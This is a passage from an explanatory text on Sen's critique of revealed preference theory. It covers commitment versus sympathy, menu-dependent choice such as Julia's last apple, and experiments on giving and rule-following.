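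Some game theorists, among them Ken Binmore, would reject this description because they use the payoffs in a game to represent what the players' choices reveal. On their view, if Hana stays silent fully aware of the sentences, the years in prison were not her payoffs and she was never in a prisoner's dilemma. This view is consistent and restores the definition of preference as choice, but it makes it impossible to say, in the language of preference, that Hana and Igor escaped an outcome that both thought worse. Hana's preference for both staying silent over both confessing is like the friend's preference between the two cafés. Her choices cannot show it because, as *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* states, players choose strategies but have preferences over outcomes.

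### One ranking for four purposes

According to the same chapter, Sen found in his 1973 paper that economists used "preference" in six ways, often interchangeably. They used it to describe a person's choices, the motives behind them, or her welfare. They also used it in value judgements, saying that a person's welfare consists in satisfying her preferences, that the good of society is the sum of such satisfactions, or that a rational person chooses what she prefers. Sen worried most about the step from describing a choice to judging that it made the chooser better off.

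In *Rational Fools*, Sen objected that economists give each person one ranking and use it, as needed, to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what ought to be done, and her actual choices. Someone who had no use for these distinctions might be perfectly consistent, but Sen thought such a person would be something of a fool, hence the essay's title.

One ranking leaves out a lot, as the nurse's case shows. Suppose she can work all of Christmas Day, work half of it, or stay at home.

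| What the ranking represents | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests, leaving out sympathy | Home | Half day | Full day |
| Her welfare, including sympathy | Half day | Home | Full day |
| Her moral judgement | Full day | Half day | Home |
| Her choices | Half day | Full day | Home |

She enjoys knowing that her colleague is at home for lunch, so a half day is best for her overall. She thinks she ought to work the full day, and her choices are a compromise between the two. With all three options open, she works half the day, which happens to be best for her. But if the hospital offers only a full day or nothing, she works the full day, even though it is the worst option for her. Her manager can learn the last row of the table by watching her. The other rows are just as real, and he would need at least one of them to know whether sending her home would do her a favour.

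Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a structure that includes rankings of rankings, which he called meta-rankings. The nurse might judge it morally best to act on her moral ranking, second best to act on the ranking she actually follows, third best to act on her welfare, and worst to act on her interests alone. By this meta-ranking, she falls short of her own standard but does better than if she thought only of herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a moral meta-ranking can place Hana's other-regarding ranking above the assurance ranking, and the assurance ranking above her real one. A person can also use a meta-ranking to express a wish about her own tastes, such as wanting to like vegetarian food more.

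The economist John Harsanyi had already suggested giving each person two rankings, one for her own preferences and one for her impartial ethical judgements. Sen thought two were too few, because loyalty to a neighbourhood or a class is neither self-interested nor impartial. He proposed ranking the rankings themselves, which allows many more distinctions. Three options have six possible rankings without ties, and those six can be ordered in 720 ways.

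The extra structure doesn't predict anything until someone adds a rule about which ranking the person will act on. An observer also can't infer it from the nurse's choices, because she would behave the same way if she had no moral views and simply liked hospitals at Christmas. Sen accepted that economists would need other evidence. He had argued in 1973 that they exaggerated how hard it is to learn about people through introspection and conversation, and underestimated how hard it is to learn about them from what they do.

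### Three assumptions about self-interest

In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen split the idea of self-interest into three assumptions that economists often made together.

| Assumption | What it means | Who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | A person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes | Farah, whom other people's poverty distresses |
| Self-welfare goal | Her only goal is her own welfare | George, who aims to reduce poverty though he gains nothing by it |
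| Self-goal choice | She makes every choice in pursuit of her own goals | Someone who lets another person's goals restrict what she does, without adopting them |

The three assumptions are independent, so there are eight combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, Hana could have entirely self-centred welfare and no goal except her own welfare, and still violate self-goal choice by staying silent. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his book on Sen, Peacock observes that Sen describes violating self-goal choice and acting on an as-if ranking in strikingly similar terms.

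Sen later illustrated the idea with an airline passenger. She has a window seat and is enjoying the sun when the man beside her asks her to lower the blind so that he can play a game on his computer. She thinks the game is silly and that he would be better off reading, but she lowers the blind. On Sen's account, she does this because she doesn't think her own goals are the only ones that count, not because she has adopted the man's goal or takes pleasure in his playing.

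Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, uses the distinction to explain how he differs from Gary Becker, an economist who extended the theory of choice to family life and other matters outside the market. In Becker's theory, people can care about their children and neighbours, but they still pursue only their own interests, broadly understood. Sen believes that a person can have good reason to pursue other objectives. He adds that she can follow rules that take her beyond pursuing her own goals, even when those goals include the good of others.

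### Pettit on acting without a goal of one's own

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2005), in *Construing Sen on Commitment*, accepts half of this. He agrees that a commitment can change what a person aims at, and finds nothing mysterious in George making the relief of poverty one of his goals and pursuing it at his own expense. But he rejects the idea that commitment can set a person's goals aside and put someone else's in their place. To act intentionally, he thinks, is to pursue some goal in the light of one's beliefs. If the passenger lowers the blind on purpose, she must have a goal of her own in doing so, perhaps to be considerate or to avoid obstructing a stranger, though she may not have thought of it in those words.

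If Pettit is right, Sen can still object to treating choices as a guide to welfare. George's goals are not his welfare, so his choices still don't show what is good for him. But Sen can no longer contrast Hana's real ranking with the one she acts on. If she stays silent out of loyalty, loyalty is one of her goals, and an observer who infers it from her silence has learned something true about what she wants.

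Pettit's claim risks becoming empty in the same way as the claim that every act maximises utility. If we can choose the goal after seeing the action, we can always say that a person was pursuing a goal of her own. A goal ought to explain more than one action, especially what a person does when her first attempt fails. Suppose the blind sticks. If the passenger wants the man to be able to see his screen, she will call the crew or offer to change seats. If she only wants not to stand in his way, she will go back to enjoying the sun. Her behaviour could therefore be evidence against either goal, but not evidence that she had no goal at all, since a defender of Pettit can always propose a narrower one.

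In another reply to Pettit, Hans Bernhard Schmid accepts that every action needs a goal but denies that the goal must belong to one person. He appeals to collective goals, in one of the papers that Peter and Schmid (2005) introduce in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. Hana and Igor might aim together at short prison sentences for them both, and Hana would then stay silent as her part in pursuing that goal. Her action would make sense even though it doesn't serve a goal she holds separately from Igor. This explanation doesn't fit the airline passenger so well, because she and her neighbour are strangers with nothing to achieve together.

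### Hausman on preferences that already include duty

Daniel Hausman, another philosopher, objects to Sen's use of the word "preference". *Rational Fools* assumes that, in the usual sense of the word, a person prefers x to y only if she believes she will be better off with x. Hausman thinks this usage is unusual among economists. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), he takes a preference to be a ranking of options all things considered. When George decides to give, he has already weighed his comfort against what he thinks he owes, and as a result he prefers giving. On this view, commitment helps shape his preferences, so it cannot also compete with them.

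If preferences are all-things-considered rankings, nobody who acts on a settled judgement chooses against her preferences, which rules out Sen's most radical claim. His objection to the welfare reading becomes easier to state. Such a ranking has no built-in connection with welfare, so satisfying George's preferences may not benefit him. Hausman and Sen agree about that, so their disagreement is partly about how to use the word "preference". Hausman wants economists to settle on one meaning to avoid mistakes. Sen would keep several, which he regards as different tools, and ask economists to say which one they are using.

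The distinction matters when circumstances change. Farah and George have the same all-things-considered ranking as long as they live in the same city and read the same newspapers. If Farah moves to a rich suburb and stops seeing poverty, her distress may fade and she may give less. George would still have the same obligation to give after such a move. An economist who had recorded only that both of them preferred giving would have no reason to expect a difference. Hausman's definition allows the economist to ask why each of them prefers giving, but the answer can't be found in the ranking itself.

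### Peacock on the reason for a choice

Peacock tries to keep Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment without changing Sen's wording much. He starts with a problem in the distinction. Suppose Farah helps a friend move house because helping cheers her up, although a day at the beach would have cheered her up more. She seems to act from sympathy, because she wants to feel better. But she also chooses an act that she believes will give her less welfare than an available alternative, which is how Sen narrowly defines commitment. Sen calls sympathetic action egoistic and committed action non-egoistic, so the same act should not be both.

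Peacock solves the problem by defining commitment by the person's reason for acting. A person who acts from commitment may expect her choice to give her the most welfare possible, the least, or anything in between, provided that she has a reason she would have acted on whatever she expected for herself. Farah had no such reason for helping with the move, so she acted from sympathy. Peacock adds that the reason must be moral, in a broad sense that includes loyalty to a class or a community.

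This reading also determines where altruism fits in Sen's scheme. If a man helps his brother only because he enjoys seeing him happy, Sen would count this as self-interested benevolence. If the man cares about his brother's welfare independently of his own, he acts from commitment. Butler would have approved of the distinction, but many people would find the label "commitment" odd. A mother who gets up at night for her sick child's sake would not usually say she was acting on a moral reason. On Peacock's reading, she either belongs with the conscientious taxpayer or has no place in Sen's scheme.

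On Peacock's reading, Sen's argument keeps almost all its force. Sen can still call committed choice counter-preferential, but this now means only that the person did not choose for the sake of her own welfare. Hausman could accept this distinction as one between two kinds of reason for a preference. But Peacock's version makes commitment harder to detect than Sen's narrow definition did. If commitment always meant accepting less welfare than the person expected from some alternative, an observer with a perfect measure of welfare could detect it by looking for such choices. On Peacock's reading, George might get a warm glow from every donation, even one large enough to make giving the best option for him, and still be acting from commitment. To tell whether he was, the observer would have to know whether he would keep giving if the glow wore off.

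## Can duty be written back into the utility function?

An economist can answer Sen by redescribing the options. If a nurse works on Christmas Day because she promised to, the economist can list her options as "working" and "staying at home after promising to work", and place the second lower in her ranking. One ranking then covers her duties as well as her tastes, and she still maximises utility. Economists and philosophers have debated this answer mostly through the example of a dinner guest choosing from a basket of apples.

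### The last apple

Julia is having dinner with friends, and the fruit basket reaches her with one apple in it. She would like the apple, but she thinks it rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued from cases like this that economists cannot judge from choices alone whether those choices are consistent.

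| Basket | Julia's menu | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| One apple | Nothing, first apple | Nothing |
| Two apples | Nothing, first apple, second apple | First apple |

Julia takes the first apple from the fuller basket when she could have taken nothing, but she takes nothing from the other basket when she could have taken the first apple. Her choices violate the weak axiom, as Ben's choices between tea and coffee did. Julia's reason is easy to understand, but we have no idea why Ben chose as he did.

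Sen calls choices like Julia's menu-dependent, because her ranking of taking an apple against taking nothing changes with what else is in the basket. Osmani stresses that Julia may still be maximising on each occasion. She prefers taking nothing when there is one apple and taking an apple when there are two, and each time she chooses the option she ranks highest.

Duty is only one cause of menu dependence. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) retells another of Sen's examples, in which a woman accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but would have stayed at home if he had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Her choices also violate the weak axiom, but only because she would have learned something about her host from the longer menu. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A customer orders fish when a restaurant offers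 steak and fish, but switches to steak on hearing that it also has snails and frog's legs. He believes only a good restaurant serves those, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) distinguish the two kinds of case in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. The diner wants a good steak whatever else the kitchen offers, and the menu affects only what he believes about the steak. Julia's rule is about the menu itself, since nobody can state it without mentioning how many apples there are. The diner's and Julia's choices have the same form, but one could tell the two cases apart by giving each person more information. If a friend vouches for the restaurant, the diner will order steak from the short menu, but Julia will leave the last apple however much she hears about its quality.

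### Describing the option more fully

The usual repair is to split "taking an apple" into two options, "taking one of several apples" and "taking the last apple". Julia ranks taking one of several first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third. If we number these options 3, 2 and 1, she chooses the highest-numbered option available from each basket, so her choices are no longer inconsistent.

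This approach has much in its favour. Revealed preference theory always required a full description of the options, and if Julia cares whether she empties the basket, "taking an apple" leaves out something that matters to her. The new ranking also makes predictions that could be wrong, such as that she will take an apple from a basket of three or four and will leave the last one next week too. Because duty and taste are in the same ranking, an economist can study how they trade off, for example by finding out how hungry she has to be before she takes the last apple.

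The repair does not make utility a measure of welfare again. Julia might enjoy the last apple and feel no embarrassment about taking it. Eating it would then be best for her, even though that option has the lowest utility. An economist who adopts the repair has in effect accepted Hausman's definition of preference.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues generalize the repair. For each option x, the theorist groups the menus that contain x, putting two menus together if taking x from either is the same in every respect that matters to the person's criteria. The theorist then replaces x with a pair made up of x and its menu's group. For the apple there are two groups, baskets where it is the last one and baskets where it isn't. They prove that choices that fit a ranking still fit one after redescription, and that choices that didn't fit one may now do so, which means redescription can remove violations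 of the weak axiom without ever creating any.

### When every option includes its menu

The theorist can put all the menus in one group, which changes nothing, or go to the other extreme and give each menu its own group. "An apple from a basket of two" is then a different option from "an apple from a basket of three", and no option ever appears on more than one menu. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that nobody could then violate the weak axiom or any of the other usual conditions.

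A small calculation shows how quickly the test weakens. Suppose an observer watches a guest face five baskets, which hold one, two, three, four and five apples, and notes each time whether she takes an apple. Her choices can form 2⁵ = 32 patterns. If we leave out ties, the number of patterns that fit some ranking depends on how the observer describes the options.

| Descriptions of taking an apple | Patterns that fit a ranking |
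|---|---|
| "Taking an apple" | 2 of 32 |
| "Taking the last apple", "taking one of several" | 4 of 32 |
| "Taking an apple from a basket of one", "from a basket of two", and so on up to five | 32 of 32 |

Under the first description, the guest must either always take an apple or never take one. The second also allows Julia's pattern and its opposite, taking an apple only when it is the last. The third also allows a guest to take an apple from the baskets of two and five but from no others.

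An economist who describes Julia's options coarsely can detect inconsistent choices, but he will count her good manners among them. If he describes the options finely enough, he can fit any act of duty into a utility function, but he could fit any whim just as well. The useful descriptions lie in between, as in the second row, and someone has to decide that the difference between one apple and two matters while the difference between two and three does not. The economist can't settle this from Julia's choices alone, because he can't test them for consistency until he has decided which differences matter.

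He could start with the coarsest description, refine it only when it fails, and keep the first one that predicts what she does at later dinners. This is a sensible way to forecast her choices, but the description may still be wrong about why she makes them. The weak axiom was also supposed to test whether she is rational, and predicting her choices doesn't show that she is.

### Broome on Maurice's holidays

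The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), tried to find a principled limit on how finely one may describe the options. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs his argument, which concerns a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, so his preferences form a cycle.

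Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So he has four options, and he ranks them as follows:

home (when the alternative was Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (when the alternative was mountaineering).

The cycle is gone, but Broome asks, "Where will it all end?" If people may treat any difference as making two options distinct, they can remove every cycle this way, and requiring preferences to be transitive no longer rules anything out.

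Broome offers two remedies. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. If fear of looking like a coward is no reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, Maurice has only three options, and his preferences are cyclic again. The other remedy allows Maurice all four options but requires him to be indifferent between any two that do not differ in such a way. He would then have to rank the two ways of staying at home equally, but he ranks one first and the other last. Broome leaves open whether fear of looking like a coward is a good enough reason.

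Julia has a strong case under either remedy, because most people would recognise leaving the last apple for someone else as a reason. A man who eats stew on Monday and salad on Tuesday could not justify the change by pointing to the date, unless something about the day gave him a reason to eat differently. A religious fast would probably count, but an observer who had never heard of the religion would see only an arbitrary date.

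An observer therefore cannot apply Broome's rule without a view about which preferences are rational, and no record of choices can supply that view. The rule can also forbid distinctions that are useful for prediction. Suppose a guest refuses an apple whenever the number in the basket is prime. To predict her choices, an observer should distinguish baskets with a prime number of apples from the others. But if there is no reason to care about primes, Broome's rule forbids the distinction, and she counts as inconsistent even though her behaviour is perfectly regular.

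Followers of David Hume can't accept this, because they hold that preferences are open to rational criticism only when they conflict with one another or rest on false beliefs. Broome concludes that they must concede either that it is irrational to care about some differences, or that consistency places no limits on people's preferences between options they could actually face.

James Dreier tried to defend the Humeans by asking whether Maurice prefers staying at home, when the alternative was Rome, to going mountaineering. If he does, he cares about what he is turning down, and his choices make sense. If he has simply never noticed the cycle, they don't. But nobody can offer Maurice this choice, because if he is deciding between home and mountaineering, the alternative he turns down by staying at home is mountaineering, not Rome. Dreier's test therefore relies on what Maurice says, or on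 what he can imagine preferring.

Mamou replies that the test can also fail people who seem reasonable. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, for other reasons. She goes mountaineering because she loves skiing, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome is the option that changes with the alternative, and nothing in her story suggests that she would answer Dreier's question as Maurice does. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes that a description captures what matters to the person, and that a separate theory would have to say which descriptions do. That theory would need information about what Mauricette in fact cares about, whereas Broome's rule depends on what it is rational to care about. The observer would still have to get that information from somewhere other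 than her three choices.

### Menus, choosers and self-imposed limits

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen had no objection to maximisation, provided that what a person maximises can take account of the act of choosing. In the terms Osmani explains, the culmination outcome of Julia's dinner is whether she gets an apple. The comprehensive outcome also includes how this came about, such as what she chose from and who chose.

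Once the process counts, a ranking can depend on the chooser as well as the menu. Julia might be delighted if her host put the last apple on her plate, even though she would have the same apple, and the basket would be just as empty, if she took it herself. Chooser dependence is awkward for revealed preference theory because the host makes one of the two choices being compared. To learn that Julia likes being given the last apple, an observer has to see her reaction or ask her.

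Sen also described people who limit their own choices. A person first narrows a menu S to a subset K(S) of options she regards as permissible, then takes one that she ranks no lower than any other in the subset. Julia's K(S) contains only "nothing" when there is one apple, but everything on the menu when there are two. Her ranking can stay the same in both cases, with an apple above nothing.

On this account Julia wants the apple and holds back, whereas in the redescribed ranking she would rather have nothing than take the last apple. Both accounts fit exactly the same choices. For any limits a person follows, a theorist can build a menu-dependent ranking that produces the same behaviour by moving the impermissible options on each menu to the bottom. To tell whether Julia has lost her appetite for the apple or is restraining it, an observer must find out what she regards as permissible, from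 her or from people who share her manners. He must do this before she chooses, because K(S) could explain any choice if he were free to decide afterwards that the option she took was the only permissible one.

In another of Sen's cases, which Bossert and Suzumura cite, a man buys the government's newspaper when several papers are on sale but refuses to read it once the government has outlawed all the others. Like Julia, he takes something when there are alternatives and declines it when it is the only one left, but his reason for the limit is different. He is protesting, and he might go on reading the paper if its rivals had merely gone bankrupt. An observer who described his choice as "declining the last newspaper" would describe what he did correctly but misunderstand why, and would discover the mistake only if circumstances changed.

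### Choice under a stated norm

Bossert and Suzumura wanted to keep the methods of revealed preference theory while allowing for norms like Julia's. They represent a norm as a list N of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from it. For Julia's two baskets, the rule about the last apple puts one pair on the list, the menu with a single apple and that apple. The admissible set A(S) is the set of options on a menu S that the norm does not forbid, and every menu must have at least one admissible option.

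On their account, a person who takes x from a menu reveals that x is at least as good as every admissible option on it, but reveals nothing about the forbidden ones. Julia's refusal of the last apple no longer shows that she prefers taking nothing to taking an apple. Her choice from the other basket still shows that she ranks the first apple at least as high as taking nothing, and the two choices no longer conflict.

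The theory can still fail. Bossert and Suzumura prove that a person's choices fit some ranking, given the norm, exactly when she chooses from each menu every admissible option that her choices reveal to be at least as good as all the admissible options there. Her choices can reveal this directly or through a chain of comparisons, and she may choose more than one option when several are equally good. Suppose Julia took the first apple from a basket of two but nothing from a basket of three. The norm against taking the last apple allows her to take any apple from either basket. Her first choice reveals that the first apple is at least as good as nothing, and her second that nothing is at least as good as any of the three apples. By that chain, the first apple is at least as good as everything in the basket of three, so she should have been willing to take it. Since she wasn't, her choices fit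 no ranking, even given the norm.

Bossert and Suzumura's approach also covers more than an earlier one by Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner, who had built politeness into the rule of choice. In Baigent and Gaertner's model, the guest takes the second-best item whenever one is uniquely the best. This works when she is choosing between a large and a small slice of cake. But Bossert and Suzumura imagine a basket with one apple and one orange, and a guest who prefers apples. Under the earlier model she would take the orange, but good manners don't require this, since everyone else at the table may prefer oranges. With an explicit list of forbidden choices, the theorist can specify what the norm covers without deriving it from the guest's tastes.

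Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on the list, so the theorist has to know the norm beforehand, just as he had to know K(S). This is easy with table manners, because the rules are common knowledge and he could ask any other guest. It is much harder with a private conviction, such as George's about what he owes the poor.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that the model also assumes that people never break the norm. They describe a man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He takes the only mango in the bowl, although he would have left the only pear. If the model forbids only choices he never makes, it can't forbid taking the mango, yet he may accept the rule for both fruits and think a mango is worth breaking it for. Redescription handles this case easily, since he can rank taking the last mango above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the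 last pear. It also handles the nurse who would give up £5 to keep her word, but not £50. This lets the economist weigh duty against other things, but the theory then rules out less. An observer who doesn't know beforehand how much the man likes mangoes can't predict which fruit would tempt him.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also disagree with Bossert and Suzumura about how far such models answer Sen. Bossert and Suzumura claim to have achieved a "peaceful co-existence" between Sen's criticism and the theory he criticised. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that every successful repair, including their own, supports Sen, because a theorist can make the repair only if he already knows what the person cares about. A theorist who has never heard of the rule about the last apple will list Julia's options as pieces of fruit and find her inconsistent. Starting from her preferences instead of her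 choices would not help, since he would still have to decide what the preferences are between. Both positions can be true, because the formal theory does survive once someone has stated the norm, and Sen denied only that choices could reveal which norm to state.

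## What do experiments show about consistency and motive?

An experimenter can control which options a person has, what each one costs, and who will find out about the choice. Changing only the prices shows whether people who give money away do so consistently. To learn why they give, or why they follow a rule, experimenters have to change something else, such as whether the recipient will find out about the choice.

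### Givers who satisfy GARP

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used a version of the dictator game, in which one person divides money between herself and an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Each of 176 students, recruited from economics courses, divided tokens under eight or eleven different budgets. Each token was worth between one and four points, at ten cents a point, and was often worth more to one of the two people than to the other. Changing the value of the tokens changed the price of giving. Afterwards, the experimenters picked one of each student's decisions at random and paid it out.

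On one of the budgets, a student had 60 tokens, worth one point each if she kept them and two each if she passed them on. Here are three ways she could divide them.

| Aim | Tokens kept | Tokens passed | She gets | Stranger gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible | 60 | 0 | $6 | $0 |
| Make both earnings equal | 40 | 20 | $4 | $4 |
| Make total earnings as large as possible | 0 | 60 | $0 | $12 |

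Forty students followed the first pattern on every budget, 25 the second and 11 the third. The other 100 were less regular, but each came closest to one of the three. Each pattern maximises a utility function, which is the student's own earnings in the first, the smaller of the two earnings in the second, and the sum of the two in the third.

Eighteen students broke at least one of the revealed preference axioms, but 14 of them would have passed GARP with a tiny change to their choices. Only three had an Afriat efficiency index below 0.95, the threshold Andreoni and Miller adopted, so they concluded that over 98 per cent of the students chose consistently with maximising utility. The test was fairly demanding. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78 per cent broke the axioms with eight budgets and 95 per cent with eleven. When they built the simulated people from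 real students' choices, the rates were still 76 and 86 per cent.

The last group of 34 students also faced a different kind of budget. A student might be due $1 while the stranger was due $13, and she could only leave both amounts alone or shrink them in proportion. Eight students shrank the amounts at least once, mostly when the stranger was due more than they were. No utility function that always rises with both people's earnings fits these choices. When Andreoni and Miller dropped that requirement, a well-behaved ranking fitted the choices of only four of the eight.

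Economics students are an unusual group, and people in the wider population differ much more in consistency. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment in the Netherlands. A blog post on an early version, *Who is rational?* (2011), gives the sample as 1,182 households. Each person made 25 choices about risk, not giving, splitting tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The computer drew a new budget line at random each time. People with more income or education were more consistent, as were men compared with women and the young compared with the old. A rise of one standard deviation in consistency went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after the researchers allowed for current income, education and family structure. They read the consistency score as a measure of how well people make decisions.

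### One record, several motives

Andreoni and Miller open by asking whether altruistic behaviour "is indeed self-interested", then treat this as a question about whether a preference ordering can describe the behaviour. Sen had objected to this step. The students' choices show that generosity can be as consistent as consumer choices, but do not show that the generous students benefited from giving.

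Three students could always equalise the earnings but for different reasons, as Farah and George did when they gave the same amounts. Karin likes to see people do equally well, Leo thinks he owes the stranger half, and Mona would be embarrassed if the stranger thought her greedy. A researcher could not tell their motives apart by giving them a hundred more budgets of the same kind.

Andreoni and Miller expected people's preferences about money to change with the setting, including how anonymous the giver was. In their experiment, students gave away an average of 23 per cent when a token was worth the same to giver and recipient. They cite two other experiments with double-blind procedures, in which even the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Average giving was 9 per cent in one and 15 per cent in the other. If Karin, Leo and Mona differ, they probably differ in how they respond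 to a change like this.

### Paying to leave a game unseen

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University to divide $10 with an anonymous receiver, who would later read the instructions and learn what the student could have given. After each student wrote down a division, but before the receivers had heard anything, the experimenters offered the student the option to take $9 and leave instead. The receiver would then get nothing and never know there had been a game.

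Staying was better than leaving with $9 both for someone who wanted only money, who could keep all $10, and for someone who also cared about the receiver, who could keep $9 and give him $1. Yet 11 of the 40 left with the $9, and nine of those had just decided to give something away.

If an economist describes the options purely as amounts of money, these nine fail the kind of test that Andreoni and Miller's students passed. Suppose Mona writes down $7 for herself and $3 for the receiver. She could have kept all $10, which is better for her than keeping $9 and no worse for the receiver, who gets nothing either way. So her first choice reveals that she strictly prefers the $7 and $3 split to $9 for herself and nothing for him. When she takes the exit, she reveals the opposite preference.

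Mona might have wanted to get out of an awkward decision, or might have taken the experimenters' offer as a hint. Dana and colleagues tested these explanations with a second group of students and a private version of the game. Any money given would reach the receiver with a note thanking him for his time, so he would never know anyone had chosen to give it. The decision was just as awkward and the $9 offer just as much of a hint, but only one of 24 students left, compared with nine of 21 in a repeat of the original game. The groups are small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. It suggests that the students who left the original game cared about what the receiver would think or expect. Not everyone was motivated only by this, since 13 of the 24 students in the private game gave something, and none of them took the exit.

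An economist can fit Mona's behaviour with a richer utility function, and Dana and colleagues suggest one themselves:

U = X − m − α|μ − m|.

Here X is the money she has to divide, m is what she gives, μ is what she thinks the receiver expects, and α is how much she minds giving a different amount. If she thinks he expects $5, her utility is 5 if she gives it and 10 − 5α if she keeps everything. Her utility from leaving is 9, because a receiver who knows nothing expects nothing. She always prefers leaving to giving $5, and prefers it to keeping everything whenever α is above 0.2, so her choices no longer conflict.

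This function predicts that anyone who gives more than $1 will leave when she gets the chance, because giving the expected amount is worth 10 − μ, which is less than 9 if μ is more than $1. But in the two rounds of the original game, 26 of the 43 students who gave stayed, and their gifts averaged about $3.60. To explain why they stayed, the economist has to add another term, which could stand for concern about the receiver or for a duty to share.

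People who have been trusted also act differently when their choice is hidden. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox studied a game in which one player can entrust money to another, who then decides whether to repay the trust. More players betrayed their partners when the experimenters obscured the betrayal, although the money at stake was the same.

### Notice of a fundraiser

When a fundraiser is already at the door, a householder's decision to give or refuse does not show whether she would rather he had not come. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) reports an experiment that gave some households a chance to avoid the visit. In 2008, fundraisers approached 7,668 households in towns around Chicago on behalf of either a local children's hospital or an out-of-state centre for hurricane research. Some households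 had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

The warning should make people who enjoy giving more likely to be at home, and people who give only because they hate refusing more likely to be out. About 41 per cent of households opened the door when they had no warning. The plain flyer lowered this by about 4 percentage points but left the share of households that gave almost unchanged, perhaps because the two groups' responses roughly offset each other. The flyer with the box lowered the share opening the door by about 10 points and the share giving by about 2. The fall in giving is large, since only about 7 per cent gave to the hospital and 5 per cent to the research centre without a flyer, but it is not statistically significant for the hospital alone.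 Almost all of the fall was in gifts of $10 or less.

Some people who stayed away might have been happy to give but disliked talking to strangers. They could have donated by post or online, but only one of the 7,668 households did. DellaVigna and colleagues also considered whether the flyers made the charities look worse, but this would not explain why small gifts fell and large ones did not.

DellaVigna and colleagues started with a richer utility function, in which a householder gets utility from her remaining money and from giving, and loses some if she gives less than $10 while the fundraiser is watching. For the hospital, they estimated this loss at $3.75 for giving nothing, shrinking steadily to zero at $10. For example, a woman might get 70 cents' worth of satisfaction from each of the first ten dollars she gives (in their model, the satisfaction per dollar falls as she gives more).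 Left alone, she gives nothing, because she values each dollar more than the satisfaction of giving it. At the door, refusing would lower her utility by the equivalent of $3.75, while giving $10 would lower it by only $3, so she gives $10 but would have preferred no visit. They estimate that about half the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. On average, a visit for the hospital lowered welfare by $1.10 for each household contacted and raised 24 cents after costs.

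The experiment separates a wish to give from a wish not to refuse, but it doesn't show whether people avoid refusing because it is unpleasant or because it feels wrong. A man who believes he must never turn away someone who asks for help might also tick the box, so that nobody asks. The estimate of $3.75 would then partly measure the strength of his principle, and adding it to his other losses of welfare would repeat the inference from choice to welfare that Sen rejected. The result also concerns small gifts made under pressure. In a 2012 summary for Oxford University Press, DellaVigna and colleagues conjectured that it would extend to phone appeals and charity auctions, but less to appeals by post.

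### Waiting alone at a red light

All these studies involve someone who gains from a gift. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used a task with no such person. Most of their 14,034 participants were online workers, who moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line. Each began with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The circle had to pass a traffic light, and participants were told, "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green." They were anonymous, nobody punished them for going through on red, and doing so hurt no one. Waiting cost them about half of what they could have earned.

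Even so, 70 per cent waited. Some may not have noticed that waiting cost them money, so Gächter and colleagues had another group answer questions about the payments first, and 58 per cent of that group waited. Other experiments found similar rates. In a laboratory at Nottingham, 60 per cent of students waited, as did 58 per cent of 363 Americans and, in a more abstract version with no traffic light, 55 per cent of 192 Swedes. In five countries, 56 per cent of participants followed a different pointless rule, about which bucket to put balls in.

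Having ruled out money, punishment and harm to others as reasons to follow the rule, Gächter and colleagues were left with two explanations. People might respect rules as such, or they might want to do what others expect. To distinguish between these, the researchers had participants choose whether to wait in each of five scenarios. As the share of other people who disapproved of breaking the rule rose from under a fifth to over four fifths, the proportion who waited rose from 35 to 56 per cent. Nineteen per cent waited in all five scenarios, 29 per cent in none, and 30 per cent began to wait once enough people disapproved. The other 22 per cent switched back and forth. When the scenarios instead varied how many others obeyed the rule, 20 per cent waited in all five.

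An economist can fit any of these people by subtracting a penalty k from the utility of crossing on red. A participant waits if k outweighs the ten or so units she saves by crossing. If k can take any value in each scenario, the model fits all 32 possible patterns of answers, just as the finest description of Julia's apples did. But if k cannot fall as disapproval rises, only six patterns fit: waiting always, never, or from the second, third, fourth or fifth scenario onwards. Someone who tossed a coin in each scenario would produce one of these six patterns about 19 per cent of the time, whereas 78 per cent of the participants produced one. The economist has therefore learned something about how people respond to disapproval, but not what motive k represents. Waiting was more common among people prone to shame, and someone who waits to avoid feeling ashamed is looking after her own welfare.

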